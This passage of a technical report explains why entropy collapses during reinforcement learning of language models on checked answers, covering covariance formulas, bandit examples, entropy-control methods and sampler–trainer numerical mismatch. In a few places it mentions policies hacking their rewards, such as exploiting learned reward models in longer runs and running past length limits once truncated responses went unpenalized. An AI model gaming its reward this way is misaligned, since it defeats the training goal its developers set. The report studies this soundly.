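Another of Dymetman's tests also suggests that the path training takes affects the result. With the restriction removed, the policy could represent the filtered model, but training still collapsed when $\beta$ was small. The collapse was much milder when training started from a solution learned with a larger penalty.

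Nobody knows how closely a large language model can match the filtered model for a real verifier, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. The experiment does show that collapse can occur without a faulty reward or sampling noise.

### How one update changes entropy

A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, $z_a$, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Suppose every token in every context has its own logit that training can adjust separately, which theorists call a tabular policy. If an update changes the logits by small amounts $\Delta z_a$, each probability changes by about $\pi(a)$ times the difference between $\Delta z_a$ and the average change. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

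$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\Delta\pi(a)\log\pi(a)=-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z_a\big).$$

Differentiating the entropy also produces the sum of the $\Delta\pi(a)$, but it disappears because probabilities always add up to 1.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, combined this result with two learning rules. In natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for its effect on the policy's probabilities, a logit changes by the learning rate $\eta$ times the advantage $A(a)$. This gives

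$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big).$$

In plain policy gradient the logit changes by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, so $\pi(a)A(a)$ takes the place of $A(a)$ in the covariance.

Entropy falls when the tokens that are already likely under the policy are also the better ones, because raising their probability concentrates the distribution. It rises when a rare token is better. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If only the likely token is rewarded, entropy falls by 0.22 per unit of learning rate under natural policy gradient and by 0.07 under plain policy gradient. If only the rare token is rewarded, entropy rises at the same rates until the two tokens are equally likely, and then falls.

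The formula includes advantages but has no term for whether the reward is right. Two policies with the same probabilities and advantages will have the same entropy curve, even if one is learning from a perfect answer key and the other is learning an exploit. So we can't tell from falling entropy whether a policy is hacking its reward. An exact reward will often lower entropy too, since a competent model's likely answers are more often right, and Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training.

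Real language models don't meet these assumptions. They don't have a separate logit for each context, so an update to one sentence changes the probabilities in many others. Clipping also changes entropy, and Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that making more updates on each batch amplifies any change in entropy already under way. Cui and colleagues tested the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model without clipping, treating each whole response as one action, and found that the covariance and the drop in entropy followed similar curves. This supports the formula as an account of one influence on entropy, but it doesn't show that the formula can predict entropy in an ordinary run with clipping and several updates per batch.

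### Common correct answers crowd out rare ones

The plain gradient also raises the logits of common correct responses more than those of rare ones. With a 0/1 reward and accuracy $\mu$, every correct response has an advantage of $1-\mu$, so its logit rises by $\eta\,\pi(y)(1-\mu)$. A response that is three times as common gets three times the increase because the policy samples it three times as often.

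For example, a prompt might have one wrong response with probability 0.6 and two correct ones with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. The logits of the correct responses rise by 0.18 and 0.06 per unit of learning rate. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the ratio of their probabilities grows from 3:1 to about 8:1 when accuracy reaches 90%, and to about 24:1 at 99%. The optimum with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 3:1. Exact natural policy gradient would also keep it there, because both correct responses have the same advantage.

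This narrowing can happen even with a perfect verifier, no sampling error and small steps. It is gradual, and accuracy rises throughout, so it resembles entropy collapse rather than a sudden crash. It could be weaker or stronger in a language model than in the example, because rewarding one solution also changes the probability of others that share its steps.

### A bandit in which the best option loses ground

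Narrowing to one correct answer doesn't reduce accuracy, but with graded rewards a policy can also narrow towards an answer that isn't the best. The simplest case is a bandit, where the policy makes a single choice among options called arms, each with its own reward. The table shows one exact step of plain policy gradient on three arms, per unit of learning rate.

| | Best arm | Second-best arm | Worst arm |
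|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.86 |
| Change in logit | 0.007 | 0.036 | −0.043 |
| Change in probability | −0.0012 | 0.0049 | −0.0037 |

The average reward is 0.86, so the best arm has an advantage of 0.14 and the second-best has 0.04. Multiplying each advantage by the arm's probability reverses the order, so the second-best arm's logit rises by 0.036 and the best arm's by 0.007. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best arm becomes less likely. Entropy falls by 0.014, but the average reward rises by 0.0032, so an engineer watching the reward curve would see nothing wrong.

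With exact gradients, the best arm recovers. Once the worst arm is less than a ninth as likely as the best one, the average reward exceeds the second-best arm's reward of 0.9, so that arm's advantage turns negative and its logit starts to fall. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) cite a proof that the exact softmax gradient always reaches the best arm, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps, and note that it can spend a long time on a plateau first.

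Exact natural policy gradient avoids the detour because it changes the logits in proportion to the advantages. The best arm's logit therefore increases the most from the start, and the error shrinks exponentially.

### How sampling can lock in a worse arm

Training software can't compute an exact gradient for a language model, because it would need the reward of every possible response. Instead, it estimates the gradient from the responses the policy samples. Mei and colleagues showed that using this estimate in place of the exact gradient reverses the ranking of the two methods.

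In this setting, the policy samples one arm per step. The update estimates that arm's reward as $r(a)/\pi(a)$ and every other arm's as zero, and these estimates are correct on average. Suppose we run natural policy gradient on the bandit above with a learning rate of 0.1. If the policy samples the second-best arm, that arm's logit rises by 0.1 × 0.9/0.9 = 0.1 and the other logits stay the same. The policy is then more likely to sample that arm again, and each time it does, the logit rises further.

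The odds of sampling either of the other arms start at 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and fall by at least 8.6% each time the policy samples the second-best arm. Over infinitely many steps, these odds add up to less than 1.3. The policy therefore has at least a 27% chance of sampling the second-best arm at every step and never sampling the best one.

Under plain policy gradient, the sampled arm's logit rises by $\eta\,r(a)(1-\pi(a))$, which is 0.009 for the same first step. The increase shrinks as the arm's probability approaches 1. If the policy kept sampling one arm, the chance of sampling another would fall only in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The sum of $1/t$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the policy will eventually sample another arm.

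Mei and colleagues call this property the committal rate. It is the largest power $\alpha$ for which $1-\pi_t(a)$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^{\alpha}$ when the policy samples arm $a$ at every step (or the limit of such powers, if there is no largest one). The rate is 1 for plain policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient. They proved that a method is guaranteed to reach the best arm only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. A low rate does not guarantee success, since a method that never updates the policy has a rate of zero.

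For plain policy gradient, they prove that the shortfall in average reward goes to zero in probability. This is slightly weaker than what they claim in their discussion, that every run succeeds with probability 1, but it rules out any positive chance of settling permanently on a worse arm.

They also proved a trade-off for methods that treat the best arm and at least one worse arm alike in this respect and don't lower the best arm's probability when they sample it. Such a method can't both be certain to reach the best arm and have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$. In practice, they suggest running a fast method several times from different random seeds and keeping the best run.

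These theorems assume a unique best arm and noiseless rewards that are always above zero. RLVR usually breaks the first assumption because many responses are correct, and the last because wrong responses earn zero. The third arm in the example also earns zero, but the 27% figure doesn't depend on that.

The baseline makes a larger difference. Mei and colleagues showed that natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 if the update subtracts a baseline between the best and second-best rewards, because sampling a worse arm then lowers that arm's logit. GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, so a group of identical rollouts leaves the policy unchanged instead of committing it further to that response. If the reward is exactly 0 or 1, a wrong response never gets a positive advantage, so the policy cannot commit to a wrong answer by reinforcing its own wrong samples.

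With graded rewards, training can still reinforce a suboptimal arm. In the example bandit, a group of 16 rollouts has a 44% chance of not including the best arm, and any positive advantage in such a group goes to the second-best arm. With 64 rollouts, the chance drops to about 4%.

It is also unclear which method language-model training resembles more. Exact natural policy gradient is impractical at this scale because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the model. But engineers usually train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so steps don't necessarily shrink as gradients do. Mei and colleagues proved that another method, which divides the whole gradient by its length, also has an infinite committal rate and can converge to a worse arm. Adam rescales gradients too, but their theorems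 don't cover it.

### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Training can also stall when an exact reward barely distinguishes between the policy's responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's responses to a prompt. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem covers language models that write one token at a time, but assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

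Razin and colleagues call a reward model perfectly accurate if it ranks every pair of responses correctly. Such a model can still give nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, with large differences only among responses the policy almost never writes. They proved that, for tabular policies, learning from such a reward can take arbitrarily long, while a policy can learn quickly from a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly if that model gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

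The experiments testing this idea trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated another model's scores as the true reward. One group of runs used the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. Another used a version that kept the same ranking but moved the scores closer together, reducing the variance to 0.111. The rest used five learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630.

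The squeezed reward raised the true score more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one learned model even worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the learned models' advantage faded, and the true score could fall because of reward hacking. The comparison covers only seven reward functions, so the correlations the paper reports between variance and progress are rough. The runs on the true reward are the cleanest evidence here, because the squeezed version isn't strictly ungameable. It ranks single responses correctly but can still rank two randomized policies wrongly.

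For a 0/1 reward, the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the policy's accuracy on the prompt. It is 0.25 when the policy is right half the time and about 0.01 when it is right 1% of the time. GRPO partly compensates for low variance by dividing by the standard deviation, but this doesn't help when every rollout fails. At 1% accuracy, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct answer and so provide no signal.

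Low reward variance, which slows learning, can also make a collapse permanent. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a 7-billion-parameter run whose accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000 and never recovered. The run used Clip-Cov, a method that Cui and colleagues designed to prevent entropy collapse by blocking updates on some of the tokens with high covariance. Responses had grown until they hit the length limit. Most updates around that time had no differences in reward to learn from, which explains why the policy couldn't recover but not why its accuracy fell in the first place.

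## Falling entropy in runs scored against known answers

In mathematics and programming runs with checked answers, entropy usually falls, as theory predicts, and it can fall very fast. Accuracy normally rises at the same time, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong.

### Most of the entropy goes early

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open-weight base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They chose tasks with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking, and by default they used no KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training produced only 7% of the accuracy gain.

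A curve with two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, described how accuracy $R$ varied with entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

With illustrative values of $a=0.3$ and $b=0.8$, accuracy is 25% at an entropy of 0.6, 47% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The curve therefore implies a maximum accuracy of $b-a$, which the policy would reach at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs on Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve when used to train the same model.

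A good fit doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if something else drove both. Changing entropy deliberately is a better test. The curve slopes downward, so if it described cause and effect, keeping entropy high would reduce accuracy. Cui and colleagues kept it high with KL-Cov, which puts a KL penalty on the tokens whose updates would lower entropy most, and accuracy rose. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it plateaued under plain GRPO. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

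The curve therefore describes ordinary runs. Cui and colleagues limit it to runs without entropy control, and they note that researchers using other models or off-policy data have seen different patterns.

### DAPO and Skywork-OR1

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems. With plain GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts for some prompts became nearly identical. The model reached 30% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model.

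The developers raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. This change, called Clip-Higher, kept entropy up. It was one of five changes and raised the score from 36% to 38%. The largest gain, from 42% to the final 50%, came from dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. The developers added the changes one at a time, so each one's measured gain might have been different in another order. Low entropy also makes rollouts alike, so dynamic sampling may have offset some of the harm from the entropy collapse. Still, these scores are weak evidence that falling entropy caused most of the shortfall.

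In the same report, entropy and response length both grew because GRPO penalized long stretches of gibberish too little. GRPO averages the loss within each response, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. The developers fixed this by giving every token equal weight.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The baseline run sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts and made one update per batch, with no entropy bonus, yet it scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 after 2,700 steps. Smaller batches and fewer responses per prompt didn't cause a collapse either. When the researchers made several updates per batch, entropy fell faster and test accuracy was generally lower.

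Two other experiments by He and colleagues linked low entropy with poor learning. A larger entropy bonus slowed the fall in entropy and improved test accuracy. Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, left entropy near zero from the start or within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. These comparisons are more informative than a fitted curve because the researchers changed a setting and observed the effect. But each setting affects more than entropy. For example, extra updates on a batch train the policy on outdated rollouts, and a lower temperature changes which responses it learns from.

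Making one update per batch doesn't prevent entropy collapse in general. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero with either one or eight updates per batch, and most of the drop came within 50 steps. The starting model may explain why results differ between runs. The main experiments in *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) all used one update per batch. Entropy approached zero by about step 1,000 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but didn't drop below 0.2 until around step 5,000 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

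Entropy often falls when the reward checks answers against known ones, but this depends on the model and the training settings. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports a 200-step run of the DAPO algorithm on Qwen3-14B-Base in which entropy gradually increased and accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 50.9%.

### What kind of variety disappears

A fall in entropy can mean that the model makes fewer errors, that it words the same solution in fewer ways, or that it has lost whole kinds of correct solution. *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, from November 2026, separates these cases. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer to a prompt, the entropy over whole responses is

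$$H=H_{\text{right/wrong}}+p\,H_{\text{correct}}+(1-p)\,H_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, and the other two measure the variety among correct responses and among wrong ones.

The earlier KL-penalty example had three correct responses and nine wrong ones. Of the reference model's total entropy of 2.39, about 1.98 came from variety among the wrong responses and only 0.09 from variety among the correct ones.

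The paper then distinguishes between two kinds of variety among correct, validly reasoned responses, which can use different strategies or word the same strategy differently. A model might solve an equation by factoring it or by completing the square, and write out either method in many ways. Losing some of the wordings is mostly harmless, but losing one of the methods could matter on a problem where the other doesn't work.

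Average entropy per token can also fall because more responses are correct. In all 12 of the paper's comparisons, wrong responses had higher token entropy than correct ones. The gap remained when the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, and it was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 cases. If correct responses average 0.2 and wrong ones 0.4, a rise in accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers average entropy from 0.34 to 0.26, even though neither kind of response has become less varied. This effect may account for part of Cui and colleagues' curve, but it can't account for a fall to nearly zero, which requires correct responses to become less varied too.

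### How to recognize a harmful loss

The most common test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems, while another always solves the first and never solves the second. Both average 50% accuracy on single attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the second will still solve only one. Pass@k can therefore detect narrowing that single-attempt accuracy misses, though more attempts also produce more correct answers by luck.

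Researchers can also count distinct strategies. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* does this by raising $e$ to the entropy of the distribution over valid strategies. Four equally common strategies count as 4, but if one has 97% of the probability and the others 1% each, they count as only 1.18. The paper defines correct-solution mode collapse as training concentrating the policy on a substantially smaller effective set of strategies. It calls the collapse harmful only if pass@k at large $k$ also falls or results outside the training distribution also get worse.

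The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and five variants of it. The table shows single-attempt accuracy and pass@64 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. It also shows the effective number of strategies as a share of the starting model's.

| Training method | 3B: accuracy | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: strategies kept | 7B: accuracy | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
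| None | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% | 72.8% | not given | 93.5% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

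GTPO came closest to harmful collapse. Its entropy was near zero a quarter of the way through training, and it lost the most strategies and had the largest drop in pass@64. Its single-attempt accuracy still rose well above the starting model's, so tracking only that accuracy would have missed the damage. The other methods had smaller losses, and several of the 3B models ended with slightly higher pass@64 than at the start.

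The amount of entropy is a poor guide, as the results for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov show. Both methods restrain high-covariance updates. At 3B, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy and the best average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.75%. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but averaged 23.35%. Most of that gap comes from six competition problems with one attempt each, so it isn't strong evidence that Clip-Cov is better. At 7B, KL-Cov had the best average, 35.72%, and the Clip-Cov run crashed permanently, as described earlier. The table reports Clip-Cov's results from step 3,600, before the crash. It gives 72.8% for MATH500, but the paper's text gives 60.8% at the same step.

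Verma reports the same mismatch in other runs. Some low-entropy runs were improving, while a run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy but its accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

Methods that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but this comparison rests on six models at one size and five at the other, with one run each. All five benchmarks test mathematics, so they give little evidence about results outside the training distribution. In a broader test, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by RLVR. The RLVR model scored about the same on following instructions, general knowledge and safety, and higher on a harder knowledge test. They don't report its entropy, so the result can't show whether an entropy collapse would have damaged those abilities.

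### What holding entropy up achieves

Two papers from 2026 trace the fall in entropy to individual tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. In GRPO runs, the updates that lowered it dominated during the first 50 steps. The paper's method, OPEFO, rescales the two groups of updates so that their estimated effects cancel. If the estimated effects total 3 for the lowering updates and 1 for the raising ones, OPEFO multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both total 1.5.

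The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Entropy during training | Accuracy | Pass@32 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | Falls to nearly zero | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Falls to nearly zero | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | Grows out of control after about 400 steps | 47.8% | 50.1% |
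| Clip-Higher | Collapses less but oscillates | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| OPEFO | Stays stable | 52.4% | 62.4% |

The two GRPO versions had almost the same entropy curve, but their accuracy differed by 4.6 points. Although they also differed in learning rate and number of updates, the gap shows that two runs can lose entropy equally fast and end up with quite different abilities. The entropy bonus produced the highest entropy and the lowest pass@32, so the extra variety didn't help the model find more solutions.

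OPEFO had the best scores, but its advantage over GRPO with one update per batch was only 2.3 points. For each method, the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks they reported. The paper's ablation table mislabels the scores of GRPO with eight updates as those for one update, which makes partial versions of OPEFO appear about five points better than the baseline. Using the one-update score from the main results, the gap is below one point. With the entropy bonus, the reported pass rate on AIME 2024 falls from 46.9% with 8 attempts to 43.9% with 16, which is impossible if both figures come from the same set of samples.

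GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If there are two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, then in Luo and colleagues' approximation, rewarding the likely token lowers entropy by about 0.09 per unit of advantage and step size, while rewarding the rare one raises it by about 0.35. The policy samples the likely token four times as often, so the two effects cancel if both tokens have the same average advantage. Luo and colleagues proved that this cancellation holds for any distribution. Likely tokens therefore don't lower entropy just by being sampled more often. They also have to appear more often in the better responses, which fits the covariance formula.

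Because the opposing effects nearly cancel, a small change to the updates can reverse the fall in entropy. The STARE method multiplies the updates of the most surprising 10% of tokens in above-average responses by 1.1 whenever average entropy is below 0.3. Without that threshold, a factor of 1.01 slowed the fall, 1.05 made entropy grow steadily, and 2 made it diverge.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 5,000 steps with and without STARE. Without it, entropy approached zero and accuracy on AIME stopped improving around step 1,000. With it, entropy stayed near 0.3 and accuracy kept rising until the end. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 54.4% with STARE and 49.1% without it, and pass@32 was higher with STARE throughout training. STARE also raised average accuracy in larger models, from 46.1% to 52.0% at 14 billion parameters and from 56.1% to 60.7% at 32 billion.

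Eight versions of STARE, which reweighted different groups of tokens, all slowed the fall in entropy and beat the baseline on AIME 2024 by 2.5 to 7.1 points. This is some of the best evidence in this report that entropy collapse limits long runs, but the reweighting also changes what the model learns. The tokens that STARE strengthened included words such as "but" and "instead", which often introduce a correction, so some of the gain may come from teaching the model to check its work.

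More entropy helps only up to a point. Luo and colleagues found that without the threshold, entropy settled too high and training suffered. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) held entropy at controlled levels and also found that performance was best at an intermediate level. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes runs in which Clip-Higher prevented entropy collapse but accuracy still stalled later. Between steps 80 and 200, rigid templates built on "so" and "let" replaced words like "wait" and "perhaps", a change the paper links to excessive entropy.

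### How much the answer check rules out

The rewards in these runs were nearly impossible to game if the task was to give the right final answer. The DAPO developers had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer, which makes errors in reading the answer less likely. Rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers, and accuracy on separate test problems rose while entropy fell. Reward hacking is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in entropy, although some rewarded answers may have come from poor reasoning.

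A high training reward can be misleading even without hacking. In the OPEFO experiments, the two GRPO versions had the lowest entropy and the highest training reward, but OPEFO did better on the tests. Ye and colleagues found a similar gap on Countdown, the number puzzle with an exact check. Every ten steps, they discarded all but the largest component of the weight changes. The training reward was much lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was nearly the same. They concluded that ordinary GRPO may overfit its training problems. Overfitting doesn't exploit the checker, because the answers a model learns by fitting the training set are still correct.

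An accurate checker doesn't prevent problems in the rest of the training system either. He et al. tried excluding responses that ran past the length limit, so that the policy received no penalty for them. Accuracy among the responses that finished kept rising, but more and more responses ran over the limit, and overall accuracy fell. They called this a form of reward hacking. The checker had made no mistakes, but the exclusion had changed the goal from answering correctly to answering correctly whenever the response finished.

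None of these studies trained the same model with both an exact checker and a flawed one while keeping everything else fixed, so they can't show whether checker errors make entropy fall faster. Most of them also used Qwen models, and the speed of the fall may differ in other model families.

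## Sudden collapse caused by numerical mismatch

Some runs that are scored against known answers improve for hundreds of steps and then quickly lose most of their accuracy. One cause is the training-inference mismatch, a small difference in token probabilities between the program that samples the rollouts (the sampler) and the program that trains on them (the trainer). Training can amplify this difference into a large error.

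### Reports of sudden crashes

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes four failed GRPO runs at ByteDance. The runs trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools, using 1,024 rollouts per step. After a period of stable learning, the gradients exploded and the model collapsed. Standard fixes didn't help. Runs with only one update per batch crashed too, so repeated updates on old rollouts couldn't be the whole cause.

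Mixture-of-experts models seem especially prone to such failures. Many of their layers contain smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a single update changed about 10% of the experts that a 48-layer model used on the same rollout, and that GRPO couldn't train the model properly unless the researchers held the choice of experts fixed. Verma describes a GRPO run on a mixture-of-experts model that failed at step 10, with a reward of −0.95.

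To reduce the mismatch, MiniMax calculated the output layer of its M1 model in 32-bit arithmetic, but *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites later work showing that this doesn't reliably prevent collapse. The experiments in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems with verified answers and a reward of 0 or 1. When they removed a correction for the mismatch, the run collapsed rapidly and entropy dropped sharply.

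Most of these reports leave the cause of the collapses unclear. The mismatch often grows before a collapse, but a policy that is already breaking down could also make the mismatch grow.

### Why the two programs calculate different probabilities

Computers round the result of each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that can represent 2 and 3 but nothing in between. In this format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because each addition gives 2.5, which rounds down to 2. Language models usually run in 8 or 16 bits, so each error is much smaller, but calculating the probability of one token takes billions of operations.

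The sampler generates a response one token at a time, while the trainer processes all the response's tokens in parallel. Engineers optimize each program for its own job, so the two use different kernels, the small routines that do calculations on a graphics processor. Even the same kernel can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Many systems also use quantization, storing the sampler's numbers in fewer bits so that it can generate responses faster.

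Most of the resulting differences in probability are tiny, but some are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares the two programs on a sentence from Qwen3-8B. The sampler generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and at most positions the trainer gave nearly the same probabilities. But after "The problem states", the trainer's most likely next token was a colon with line breaks, with a probability of about 56%. In a run on a smaller model, the average difference was small, but in the worst cases one program's probability for a token was about 2.7 times the other's.

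In a mixture-of-experts model, a small rounding difference can also change which experts the router chooses, so the token passes through different weights. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that when the trainer used 16 bits and the sampler used 8, the mismatch was worse in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using 8 bits in both effectively removed the mismatch due to quantization. So low precision is less of a problem when both programs round the same way.

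Numerical mismatch affects rare tokens more than common ones. If rounding changes a token's logit by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its log-probability changes by about $(1-p)\varepsilon$, where $p$ is its probability. The change is $0.01\varepsilon$ for a token with probability 0.99 and $0.99\varepsilon$ for one with probability 0.01. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming the Tail* that an upper bound on the mismatch follows the same pattern.

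The differences can also accumulate over a response. Suppose the trainer gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler does. The trainer's probability for the whole response is then about 1.1 times the sampler's after 100 tokens, but about 22,000 times the sampler's after 10,000. In practice the errors partly cancel, but large discrepancies are still more likely in long responses.

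### How the mismatch biases training

The policy gradient formula assumes that the current policy generated the rollouts, in which case training is on-policy. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the numerical mismatch silently makes training off-policy, even with only one update per batch, because the sampler is in effect a slightly different policy.

Marek and Ryabinin explain the damage with an example in which the reward is always 1, so there is nothing to learn. Suppose the trainer gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. When the first token appears in a rollout, plain policy gradient raises its logit by 0.40 per unit of learning rate. When the second token appears, the first token's logit falls by 0.60. If the rollouts follow the trainer's probabilities, the two effects cancel on average, because 0.60 × 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.

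Now suppose the sampler's probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. The average change in the first token's logit is 0.62 × 0.40 − 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.02. The update therefore moves the trainer towards the sampler even though the reward favours neither token. Marek and Ryabinin call this movement "drift".

If the sampler never changed, the drift would stop once the trainer also gave the first token a probability of 0.62. But the system keeps copying the trainer's new weights to the sampler. If the sampler's rounding still favours the first token, the sampler again gives it a higher probability than the trainer does, and training raises the trainer's probability further. In this example, the first token would eventually become almost certain.

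GRPO reduces drift because the advantages in a group sum to zero, but some drift remains. The expected advantage is still positive partway through a promising solution, which moves the trainer towards the sampler, and negative after a mistake, which moves the trainer away.

Marek and Ryabinin tested this account by adding a small fixed offset to the sampler's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a number puzzle. Training was least stable when rewards were 0 or 1 with no baseline, and most stable when rewards were group-centred. This fits the theory, in which rewards that are never negative produce the most drift.

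### Removing only the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests directly whether the mismatch causes collapse by removing it while keeping the model, problems, reward and update rule the same. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used sampler. VeXact uses the trainer's model code, and its kernels add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size.

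The first comparison used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training used one update per batch and no clipping, which ruled out complications from reused rollouts. With vLLM, the model improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME.

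The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3-1.7B, which has no experts. The vLLM run was again unstable and the VeXact run was much more stable, so the mismatch can cause instability without any change in expert routing.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, making four updates per batch. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 under both common ways of calculating GRPO's probability ratio, and one of those runs later collapsed to nearly zero. VeXact also stayed stable with two other random seeds, and it did better than vLLM on a larger set of problems and with a small Llama 3.2 model. The 30B comparison used only one seed.

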